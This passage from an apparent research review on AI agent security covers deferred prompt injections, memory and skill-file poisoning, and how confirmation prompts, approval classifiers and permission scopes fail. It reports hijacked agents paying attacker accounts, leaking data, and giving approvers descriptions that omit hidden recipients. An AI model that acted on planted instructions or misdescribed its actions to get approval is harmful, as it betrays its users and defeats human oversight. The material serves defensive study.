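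The attacks in training and testing also came from the same generator, which combines stock phrases. When the researchers kept some of the phrases out of training, DeFuse still caught 88% of the attacks that used them, with false alarms at 4.7%, so it can handle some new wording. The researchers say they have not tested it against an attacker who knows that it looks for conditional phrasing and avoids using any. Dean and Hu's file defence also did well in its designers' own tests before Borisov and colleagues defeated it, which is a reason for caution about DeFuse's results.

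Screening and training seem to complement each other. SecAlign stopped every immediate attack but let 11.8% of the conditional ones through. The retrained Prompt Guard 2 did better against conditional attacks than against immediate ones, of which 12.9% still succeeded. The researchers suggest that the wording that gets a conditional instruction past a model's training also makes the instruction longer and more distinctive, so a filter can spot it more easily. They recommend using both defenses but did not measure the combination.

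### How close the parallel with logic bombs is

A deferred instruction, like a logic bomb, can pass any check that looks only at behaviour, but reading the planted material can expose it before it triggers. Entry screening plays a similar role to the code reviews that Cappelli and colleagues recommended, but is less certain. A reviewer can work out what a script will do because a programming language has fixed rules, whereas an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways, and whether it does anything depends on the model that reads it.

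A deferred instruction is also much less certain to activate than a logic bomb, which runs whenever its condition holds if it has no errors. The conditional instructions in the 896 pairs took effect in 2.1% to 34.2% of trials even though the trigger always occurred, and Llama-3.1-8B often acted without waiting for it. This makes a deferred instruction a poor tool for an attacker with one chance to hit one target on a set day. The unreliability matters less to an attacker who can send the same invitation to thousands of people, which, as Nassi and colleagues point out, takes almost no extra effort. Such an attacker also doesn't need a job at the target organization, as most people who planted logic bombs did.

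Investigators may also find a deferred instruction harder to trace than Makwana's script, which Fannie Mae's logs linked to his account and laptop. After a deferred instruction takes effect, the log shows a valid tool call that follows a message from the real user. Li and colleagues note that the request that sets off the harm may be unrelated to the one that brought in the planted text, and that a defence that inspects only what arrives during the later request may find nothing. An investigator would have to review everything the agent had read in the conversation.

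Planted text usually doesn't last as long as a logic bomb. A logic bomb stays in place until it runs or somebody removes it, which took more than a year at Medco. A deferred instruction in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent has saved it where a later session will read it.

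## Planted instructions stored in memory for a later session

If an agent saves an attacker's text to memory, the text can take effect in a later conversation where nobody has opened the email it came from. In an early demonstration, Rehberger tested Gemini and it saved false details about him.

### What outlasts a conversation

Four kinds of material can outlast a conversation. Saved memories are short notes about the user or the work, such as which account a supplier uses. Skill files are written procedures for a type of task, which the agent looks up when it gets such a task and may revise afterwards. Workspace files are documents, code and project notes that the agent can reopen. Scheduled tasks start the agent at a set time without a new request from the user, like the morning routine that would have run Makwana's script. Most of the research is on memories, and a little is on skills.

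Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, distinguish two ways of writing a memory. In some assistants, the model calls a tool to save it. In others, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep, after the agent has already read any hostile text. In later sessions, the assistant typically searches for the memories most similar to the user's request. Bhowmik (2026) points out in *The Price of Safety* that this kind of search does not check whether a memory is trustworthy.

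### Three events that can each fail

Pulipaka and colleagues divide an attack on memory into three events. The system writes the attacker's text into memory, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The attack needs all three, so its overall success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | written and retrieved)

The bar means "given that", so each rate covers only the cases that got through the previous stage. Suppose 100 assistants each read an invoice with a planted note about where to send payments. Sixty save the note. Forty-five of those 60 (75%) retrieve it when the bookkeeper next asks for a payment, and 18 of those 45 (40%) pay the attacker. The overall rate is 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 18%. Testing only the 45 assistants that retrieved the note would give a rate of 40% for the same attack.

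The attack works only if a planted memory is stored, retrieved and acted on, so its overall success rate can't exceed the rate at any single stage. In tests of memories meant to cause later actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the attacker's memory from 15 of 200 documents, which caps the whole attack at 7.5%. GPT-5.5 stored planted memories in up to 99.8% of tests. Once a session had retrieved a planted memory, models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. Across all three stages, with a separate program managing the memory, the attacks changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 41% to 74% of conversational tests.

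### What the studies count

Three further studies report separate rates for storing planted instructions and for acting on them, but define those rates differently. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) ran agents through four separate sessions. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li and colleagues) compared memories with skill files. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) attacked two widely used harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

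| Study | Counts as written | Counts as success | What the later test starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong, commercial models | The stored text names the attacker's address | The agent tries to email that address | Whatever the agent stored |
| Li and colleagues | The agent calls the tool that updates memories or skills | The agent performs every step the attacker needs | Whatever the agent stored, usually in the same session |
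| Huang and colleagues | Memory contains the attacker's rule | The agent leaks information in a new session | A memory that already contains the rule |

Counting calls to a save tool can overstate how often an agent stores an instruction. Three of the models Leong tested called the save tool in 6 to 10 of their 10 runs but never stored the attacker's address. The write rates in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* may therefore be somewhat high.

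The user's request also affects whether an agent saves a planted instruction. In Leong's first session, the user asked the agent to look for company rules in a document store and save them, so an agent following that request had a reason to save the planted rule. The user in Huang and colleagues' tests only asked a question about a document.

### Four sessions with the history wiped

Leong gave each session a new conversation identifier, so the agent began each one without any earlier messages. The agent met the planted text in the first session, did harmless tasks in the second and third, and received a routine request for an email in the fourth. Both the memory database and the document store that held the attacker's text carried over between sessions. In one set of tests, agents searched the document store again during a harmless session in 1,480 of 2,520 attack runs, so for those models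 memory may not have been the only way the attack persisted.

The main results cover 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 40 runs for four of them and ten for each of the others. Seven models emailed the attacker in at least 90% of their runs, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. Eight of the models that never did had stored no usable instruction. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes saved the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. Another of the eight, Claude Opus 5, never reached a decision because a content filter ended its sessions.

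The other three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, stored the attacker's address in most runs but sent no email to it in 40 runs each. The user had asked only for a draft, and these models sent almost no email to anybody, so this result is weak evidence that they resisted the attack at the last stage. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the message, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

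Whether GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker seems to have depended on what they had written to memory. They did so in 11 of 17 runs when their memory held a plain instruction, and in none of 23 when it held a warning, a note to verify first or no mention of the address. The follow-up was exploratory, and Leong did not control what the models stored, so the association may not be causal.

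Two earlier results of zero had also been misleading. Leong first tested 21 models without a planted document in the store and found no attacks in 210 runs. Later, a bug in the memory tool discarded the text the agent tried to save. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of ten runs with the bug and in all ten without it. Leong corrected the paper in October 2026 after rerunning all 29 models. A low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety unless the researcher has checked that the attack could have worked.

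### Six defences against the same attack

Leong tested defences on nine open models, chosen because they had stored and followed the planted instruction in an earlier screening. Two later behaved differently under the same conditions, so the table covers the other seven, with 40 runs for each combination of model and defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| Two filters on the user's message | 100% with either |
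| Trained filter on retrieved documents | 100% |
| Small language model judging retrieved documents | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 100% |
| Removing the tool that recalls memories | 0% |

None of the six defenses stopped the agent from writing the planted instructions to memory. The attacker's text arrived through the document store, so filters on the user's message never checked it. The two document filters did check it but classified it as ordinary policy. Larger models may do better. Used as separate judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the planted document in 50 of 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. However, Leong tried only one planted document and did not test these judges inside a working agent.

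Removing the recall tool worked because the agent could no longer read the instruction, but the agent also lost access to anything useful it had saved. Some models found the instruction elsewhere. In a separate test, Mistral Large 3 went back to the document store, found the original text and emailed the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. When Leong also removed document search in tests on two OpenAI models, the attack never succeeded.

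### Memories and skill files

The percentages below are averages over the seven models in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* and are based on all runs, including those in which the agent wrote nothing.

| Planted text | Memory: written | Memory: succeeded | Skill: written | Skill: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to act later | 84.1% | 32.4% | 81.3% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to get a missing detail from the user first | 72.6% | 31.5% | 73.6% | 39.0% |
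| False fact | 70.3% | 40.7% | 65.6% | 58.8% |

Agents wrote false facts less often than instructions, but attacks using false facts succeeded more often once the text was written. Dividing the attack success rate by the write rate gives about 39% for delayed instructions stored in memory and about 90% for false facts stored in skill files. An agent can refuse a strange instruction, but when it relies on a false fact, it does what the user asked and gets a detail wrong, such as the account number in a payment.

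On average, models followed planted instructions more often when they were stored in skill files than in memory, but this was not true of every model. Gemini-3.1-Pro followed later-action instructions in 92.6% of runs with skills and 25.3% with memory, while Gemini-3-Flash followed them more often from memory. GPT-5.4 never followed such instructions when they were left in the conversation, but it followed them in about 35% of runs with either kind of storage. Its earlier score of zero is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it can save what it reads.

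The main test planted and triggered the text within one session. Because a planted instruction that fails at first may remain in storage, Li and colleagues also took cases in which two Qwen models had written the text but the attack had failed, and triggered them again in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the success rate among stored memories with instructions for later action rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, so about three-quarters of the initial failures succeeded on the second attempt. For skill files, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. It isn't clear why the two differ so much.

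The researchers also ran 150 tasks per model in OpenCode, a coding agent, with real files, databases and web requests in isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### OpenClaw and Claude Code

Huang and colleagues tested each harness with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max, using 360 hostile documents per model. The Claude Code results therefore don't show how Anthropic's own models behave.

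OpenClaw wrote the attacker's rule into memory in 73.7% of trials, and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions that began with the rule already in memory, it caused a leak in 55.5% of OpenClaw trials and 81.7% of Claude Code trials. Multiplying the two rates gives about 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code, so the complete attack probably worked more often on Claude Code.

The researchers also tested whether harmless work in between would weaken the rule, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 30 trials for each combination of harness and task. They report no consistent decline, but after five harmless tasks the rate had fallen in all eight combinations. Most of the drops were small, but the rate for filling in forms with Claude Code fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

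Their defence placed a reminder before and after the user's request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources or act on them without confirmation. They tested it on calendar tasks. With hostile images, it cut the rate at which agents wrote the rule to memory from 65.6% to 2.2% on Claude Code and from 50.0% to zero on OpenClaw. With plain text, 84.4% of attempts on Claude Code and 66.7% on OpenClaw still succeeded. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and both agents still leaked information in 96.7% of trials.

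### What a safe agent does at the later step

An agent that has stored something hostile can still avoid harm when the trigger arrives. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 synthetic transcripts of agents at work, some with a delayed trigger, where a later episode depends on something left by an earlier one, such as a tool result or a permission. Both episodes share one conversation, so the cases don't involve saved memory, but the final decision is similar. The unsafe agent acts on what the earlier episode left, while the safe agent, given the same material, refuses to act on it, verifies it or otherwise makes it harmless. An assistant about to pay an account number from memory could check the number in the supplier register or ask the bookkeeper.

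ATBench tests whether other models can judge finished transcripts, not how often agents behave safely. On the long delayed cases, GPT-5.4 judged 96% correctly, while the specialized safety models Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3-Guard judged 10% and none correctly. But across the whole benchmark, nearly a third of the transcripts GPT-5.4 labeled unsafe were safe.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the agents' own choices. Six models worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, with each memory labelled by source. When a request called for action and the only relevant memory came from an outside document, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 used that memory in none of 566 cases. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 347 of 349.

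### Stopping the text on its way in

Screening memories as they are written has had mixed results. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a screen that blocked none of 360 false memories. In *MemPoison* (2026), attacks succeeded about 18% and 20% of the time under two kinds of write-time check, compared with 55% to 67% across ten undefended agents. The best defence in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, which monitored incoming content and blocked unsafe writes, cut the average attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4% across four models. A filter may find nothing suspicious in a plain false statement, such as a wrong account number.

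An agent that is cautious about writing to memory also loses legitimate information, such as the new account details that suppliers send by email. In Motwani's test, eight legitimate payment accounts appeared in outside documents. Even without an added defence, GPT-6 Luna saved none of them and Haiku 5.5 saved three.

### Filtering what the agent recalls

A system could instead keep everything and rank trusted memories first. In *Utility Under Attack*, this ranking pushed out every memory needed to answer 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4%. A milder version in *MemPoison* kept accuracy near 94% on harmless tasks but still let 52% of attacks succeed.

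Bhowmik measured the side effects of four defences with no attack present, using 255 questions about five long conversations. One defence asked a model whether to trust each retrieved memory. It dropped only 2.2% of them, but because each question drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found that 2 had been dropped for good reason. The filter increased token use by 3% and had no detectable effect on accuracy, with an uncertainty of about three percentage points either way. The dropped memories were presumably seldom needed to answer the questions, but a payment can depend on a single memory.

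### Controlling what a memory can do

The strongest results come from recording each memory's source when the agent writes it, then restricting what an untrusted memory can do. Motwani compared merely displaying the source to the model with having the harness enforce it. Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action, and a payment that relied on one needed the user's approval. Each model faced 150 planted items:

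| Model | Saved | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded, labels only | Succeeded, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels were nearly enough for four of the models but clearly not enough for Llama or Terra. With enforcement, protection no longer depended on the model. The remaining 5% for Llama arose because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

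With no attacker present, all six models under enforcement completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, a drop of 3 to 14 points. The figure is the same for every model because the workload contained fifteen legitimate facts from outside, and each required one question or approval the first time an action needed it. Those fifteen exchanges account for 14% of the 105 requests. The number of questions and approvals therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, and reusing a fact adds none. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, which a real bookkeeper might not.

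Labels without enforcement caused more trouble for the careful models. Every few sessions, the software merged notes on the same topic and gave the merged note the lowest level of trust among its parts. An answer from the user could therefore become untrusted, and the model would ask for it again. With labels alone, Sonnet 5.5 completed 75% of requests without help, and 55 of its 130 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved this problem.

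*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar design that blocked all 1,152 attempts using four published attacks. Delays of up to eight sessions between planting and trigger did not weaken it, while undefended agents failed 51% to 61% of the time. Agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the defence. This seems to contradict the drop Motwani reports, but according to Motwani, the design sends some legitimate actions to the user for a one-time confirmation, so the two papers may count that step differently.

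Motwani's planted texts were simple and fixed, but a determined attacker would adapt them. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) used a search program that kept revising its attacks on an email assistant. Without defences, attacks succeeded in up to 85% of tests on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four restrictions on memory cut this to 0–5% in most configurations. The strictest blocked every attack, but the loss of usefulness depended heavily on what the user needed the assistant to do, and for some kinds of work it was too great to be practical.

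### Expiry and clean-up

Deleting untrusted memories after a set time limits how long a planted instruction can wait, but it also deletes legitimate facts. In Motwani's test, untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, but facts the user had confirmed did not expire. Between 1% and 7% of requests under enforcement needed a detail that was missing, though some of those details had never been saved.

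Deleting a hostile email doesn't remove what an agent saved to memory after reading it. When Motwani withdrew the hostile documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the planted items that undefended agents had saved were still in memory, because the notes did not record their source. With source labels, none remained, though Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories were also removed. A manual search could miss some planted items, since four of the open models Leong tested usually saved the planted material under more than one name.

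## Confirmation prompts and what an approval covers

In some of the best defences against planted memories, the last step is to ask the user for confirmation. In Motwani's tests, the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. But in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid human testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

Confirmation gates are nevertheless among the most common security measures in agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 production systems as of April 2026, and report that 15 of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent is working. Their text and both summary tables give this figure, but the table meant to list every such system seems to include only 13. Either number is a clear majority. The researchers worked from public documentation,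 so they could count the products that offer approval prompts but not the people who leave them on.

### From one payment to a whole session

Most of the products that ask do so about single actions. Claude Code's manual mode prompts before shell commands, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, prompts before each terminal command. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a plan and later the finished code changes. GitHub's Copilot CLI can take permission for an entire session. For the bookkeeper, these choices would differ as follows:

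| The approval covers | What she agrees to | What she leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One call | This amount, to this account | Whether the invoice is genuine |
| A tool | Any use of the payment tool | The payee and amount of every later payment |
| A plan | "Check the invoice, then pay it" | Details the assistant finds along the way |
| A session | All permitted kinds of action until the session ends | Nearly everything the assistant does next |

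People seem to examine plans more closely than single calls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its permission prompts. Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with safety, since a developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also comes too early to settle some details, such as an account number that the assistant hasn't looked up yet.

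An approval can last for one use, for a session or until somebody withdraws it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from broader ones. Many products put an "always allow" button beside the ordinary "allow", and each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep, because permissions granted this way usually grow during a session and seldom shrink.

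A lasting approval can be narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a version of "always allow" that applied only within a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version gave unrestricted use of a tool. Participants chose the bounded version more often, but each approval covered less. With a similar option, the bookkeeper could allow all payments to the printing firm's current account up to a fixed amount.

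Some gates accept more than yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit a call before approving it, so the bookkeeper could correct a wrong amount without restarting the task.

### When the agent has to ask

A harness that prompts the user to confirm every action is simple to build but tiresome to use. Many products therefore prompt only when an action would leave a sandbox, match a list of dangerous commands or break a rule the user has set. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if somebody has set the sandbox's limits correctly. Wang and colleagues also describe RTBAS, a research system that prompts only for actions it rates as risky. It stopped every targeted attack in its designers' tests and made the agent about 2% less useful. No product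 in the review had adopted it, although Codex similarly prompts only for commands that would cross the sandbox boundary.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that risky operations in Gemini, such as deleting a calendar event, may trigger a request for confirmation. In its example, a user tells Gemini to delete everything on Saturday. Gemini finds three events, displays their details and asks before deleting them. The prompt shows the user which events the request covers, so they can notice one they had forgotten. However, the post doesn't commit to asking every time, and it doesn't say which other operations count as risky.

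A separate Google paper on agent security, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in June 2025, is more specific. It calls for explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing significant payments or changing security settings.

Rehberger proposed confirming every sensitive tool call once untrusted content has entered the conversation, so the need for confirmation depends on what the agent has read as well as what it is about to do. On Embrace The Red, he also recommended that Gemini ask before saving any new memory. Google's principle would cover a large deletion even if the agent had read nothing hostile. Rehberger's proposal would also cover smaller actions, such as saving a false detail about the user after reading a hostile document, as Gemini did in his February 2025 demonstration.

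A bookkeeper who makes three payments a day might tolerate the extra questions from an email assistant. But a coding agent that reads web pages and runs hundreds of commands could ask so often that the answers would mean little.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop examining them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97%. These rates are only weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt carefully might also accept 97%.

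The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the correct answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

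The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so reducing the number of prompts would solve only part of the problem. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people may take more care on their own machines. Anthropic also published the result to support a change it was making to its product. Still, these reservations are unlikely to explain all of the gap between 13.6% and reliable review.

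Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. These are all reports of things going wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

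Users who answer each prompt don't necessarily read it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they agree with what the paid testers did.

A record of past approvals is therefore a poor guide to what somebody wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and that a product shouldn't treat them as consent to future requests of the same kind. This is a problem for systems that learn from earlier answers. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicts users' permission decisions with 85% accuracy, but if users made those decisions without reading the prompts, accurate predictions would only reproduce that habit.

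A hijacked agent could also deliberately wear its user down with repeated approval requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent toolkits and products and looked for limits on the number of approval requests in a run. None of the seven in which they could measure this had a limit. In five, a single model response could raise 20 requests.

### A model in place of the person

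Anthropic responded to fatigue by letting its classifier make most of the decisions. When the researchers gave the classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands, it blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that it missed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

A classifier also has to determine what an earlier "yes" covers, and it often gets this wrong. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting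 the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, and the classifier has changed since. But the August experiment doesn't show that the problem has gone away, because its commands were clearly dangerous, while the difficulty in March was ambiguous consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. The paper studies an alternative in which people set one standing rule for each type of consequence before the agent starts, and the agent asks during the work only when a rule requires it.

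Letting a model approve actions also takes those decisions away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer a model reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over how it decides. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When the agent writes the question

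Even an attentive user can judge only what the prompt displays. In the simplest design, the agent asks for permission in the chat, in its own words, and reads the reply. A "yes" shows that someone who could write in that conversation agreed to the text, but the text may not describe the call the agent is about to make.

A confirmation also does not establish who agreed. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week security exercise, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations but was not the agent's owner.

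Kodathala and colleagues tested whether approvers catch descriptions of an agent's actions that leave something out. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent has been compromised and adds a hidden copy to another address. Its description gives the correct file, recipient and subject but omits the copy. The researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved the email.

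Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they had only the agent's description, compared with 98% when other software displayed the actual call. From the description alone, they never caught a hidden recipient. They caught 96% of lookalike web addresses because the description repeated the suspicious address. Some harmful requests had exactly the same description as harmless ones, so no approver could have told them apart from the description.

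No people took part in the experiment, so these percentages don't measure how often a person would notice. But a person couldn't tell the identical descriptions apart either. An honest agent can cause the same failure. If the assistant has picked the wrong one of two printing firms, it will ask for permission to pay "the printing firm", and its question will contain the same mistake as its payment.

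Other software can forward a misleading question too. MCP's elicitation feature lets an outside service ask the user a question through the agent's application. When Kodathala and colleagues tested one version, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. MCP's specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode that bypasses the agent's application.

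Displaying the exact command means the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description, but the user can still be unsure what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that prompts typically show a command and not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains. In Wang and colleagues' review, the most informative displays were previews of file changes and summaries of a plan, while the everyday command prompts that people see most often tended to show the least.

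SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) reported that Gemini's consent check could be passed without the user's informed consent. It also reported that Google had confirmed in November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier mitigated the problem. When Szczepaniak and colleagues later tested conditional attacks on Google Assistant in August 2026, half succeeded, but the tests don't show whether the same weakness was involved.

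### When an approved action does more than expected

An approval can also fail when the prompt is accurate, the user reads it and nobody is attacking. Yang Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a separate study from the review by Wang, Li and Tian, looked for such failures in Claude Code. It distinguishes a call that falls outside what the user approved from an approved call whose effects are wider than the approval allows. In simplified notation, the harness fails if it carries out a call *c* without asking again and

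*D*(*c*) is false, or *E*(*c*, *s*) ⊈ *P*(*c*)

- *D*(*c*) is true if the approval covers the call, including the tool, the wording, the agent making the call and the session.
- *s* is the state of the machine when the call runs, including any scripts already installed.
- *E*(*c*, *s*) is everything the call does, including the effects of other programs it starts.
- *P*(*c*) is the set of effects that the approval permits.

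The symbol ⊈ means "is not contained in". The first condition describes a call outside its grant, which a harness could detect by comparing the call with a record of the approval. The second can hold even when the call matches that record exactly, because it depends on what happens after the call starts.

Wang's main example of the second kind involves Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. A commit records a set of changes, and a project can include a hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. Suppose a developer approves one exact commit command, and the project's hook adds every changed file to each commit. When the agent later runs that exact command, the hook adds a file of scratch notes that the developer never meant to record.

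This happened in 9 of 20 runs. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower command that named a particular file, and Claude Code refused it because the wording didn't match the approval. In the last run, the agent didn't try to commit. The hook added the notes every time an approved commit went ahead, so the 45% rate reflects how often the model chose the approved wording and is little evidence of how reliably the hook widened the effect.

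One of the nine runs also belongs partly in the other category. The agent had attached a harmless status command to the approved command, and Claude Code allowed the combination even though it no longer exactly matched the approved text.

Wang groups the failures into six classes and tested one of them, "tool", in two ways:

| Class | What happened in the test | Runs | Failure rate | 95% interval |
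|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file the approval didn't mention | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Argument | The hook added the notes to an approved commit | 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A stored approval, treated as coming from an earlier session, applied without a new prompt | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent tried to reach the network through a tool the user hadn't approved | 19 | 0% | 0–17% |
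| Tool (same name) | An approved command name led to a different program | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Delegation | A second agent used an approval given to the first | 19 | 95% | 75–99% |
| Semantic | The description of a command left out the file it affected | 20 | 10% | 3–30% |

The scope, argument and same-name tests mostly produced wider effects, while the temporal, delegation and different-tool tests concerned calls outside the grant. The semantic class concerns whether the prompt was accurate. Claude Code blocked every attempt to use a different tool, so it enforces some boundaries consistently. It could not detect when a familiar command name led to another program, because it checks the text of the command before the operating system decides which program to run.

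In one of the same-name runs, the model reasoned that its permission covered only reading and declined to write to a file. But the command it had used for reading had already made the change as a side effect.

### What Wang's rates depend on

All these results come from one version of Claude Code with one model. Wang tried to repeat the work on Codex but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode, and couldn't tell whether this was a limitation of that version or a configuration mistake. So it is unclear whether other harnesses would fail at similar rates.

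With 19 or 20 runs per test, even a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of 84% under the same conditions. The intervals also depend on the runs being independent, which is doubtful. All 138 runs began with a summary of a previous session in the prompt, which may have influenced what the model did.

Wang built the environments to contain the conditions for failure, so the commit test shows what happens in a project with that kind of hook, but not how many projects have one. The semantic test automatically checked whether the description named the affected file, and no person judged whether the description was misleading. Its 10% rate is therefore no reason to think that misleading prompts are a smaller problem than the others.

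Most importantly, Wang decided what each approval should cover and didn't ask users what they thought they were approving. The 100% rate in the temporal result counts as a failure only under Wang's rule that an approval ends with its session unless the user says otherwise. Claude Code's "always allow" rules are supposed to outlast a session, and somebody who clicks the button may well expect the approval to apply the next day. The test also used a rule written in advance in place of an earlier approval, rather than observing a person grant one. A user who lets an agent run a script may also not care whether a second agent runs it for the first.

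The commit example depends less on this choice, but it still depends on what the developer knows. A developer who wrote the hook would expect it to add the notes, but one who had just joined the project probably would not, and both would see the same prompt. Matching the call more strictly to the approval wouldn't help the newcomer, which is why Wang's proposed Approval Token stopped the delegated calls but almost none of the unwanted commits.

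A prompt that listed the files to be committed would give the newcomer a chance to object, but the harness would have to work out what the hook would do to produce that list. Wang suggests analysing a project's hooks and scripts before granting approval, but didn't test this. Comparing the project at approval with the project at commit would not have revealed the problem, because the hook was there both times.

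## Checking again immediately before acting

The obvious remedy for an out-of-date check is to repeat it immediately before acting, which is called re-validation. The assistant could look up the printing firm's account number again just before paying. Unlike Dean and Hu's file defence, re-validation repeats only the check, so the assistant still pays only once.

### A monitor for changing web pages

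Jiang and colleagues built a re-validation step for browser agents, which they call pre-execution validation. When the agent captures its view of the page, the software starts two monitors built into the browser. One records edits to the page's text and structure, and to properties such as whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Both run while the model plans its next step. Just before the click, the software checks for recorded changes and, if it finds any, cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed. Otherwise, the click goes ahead.

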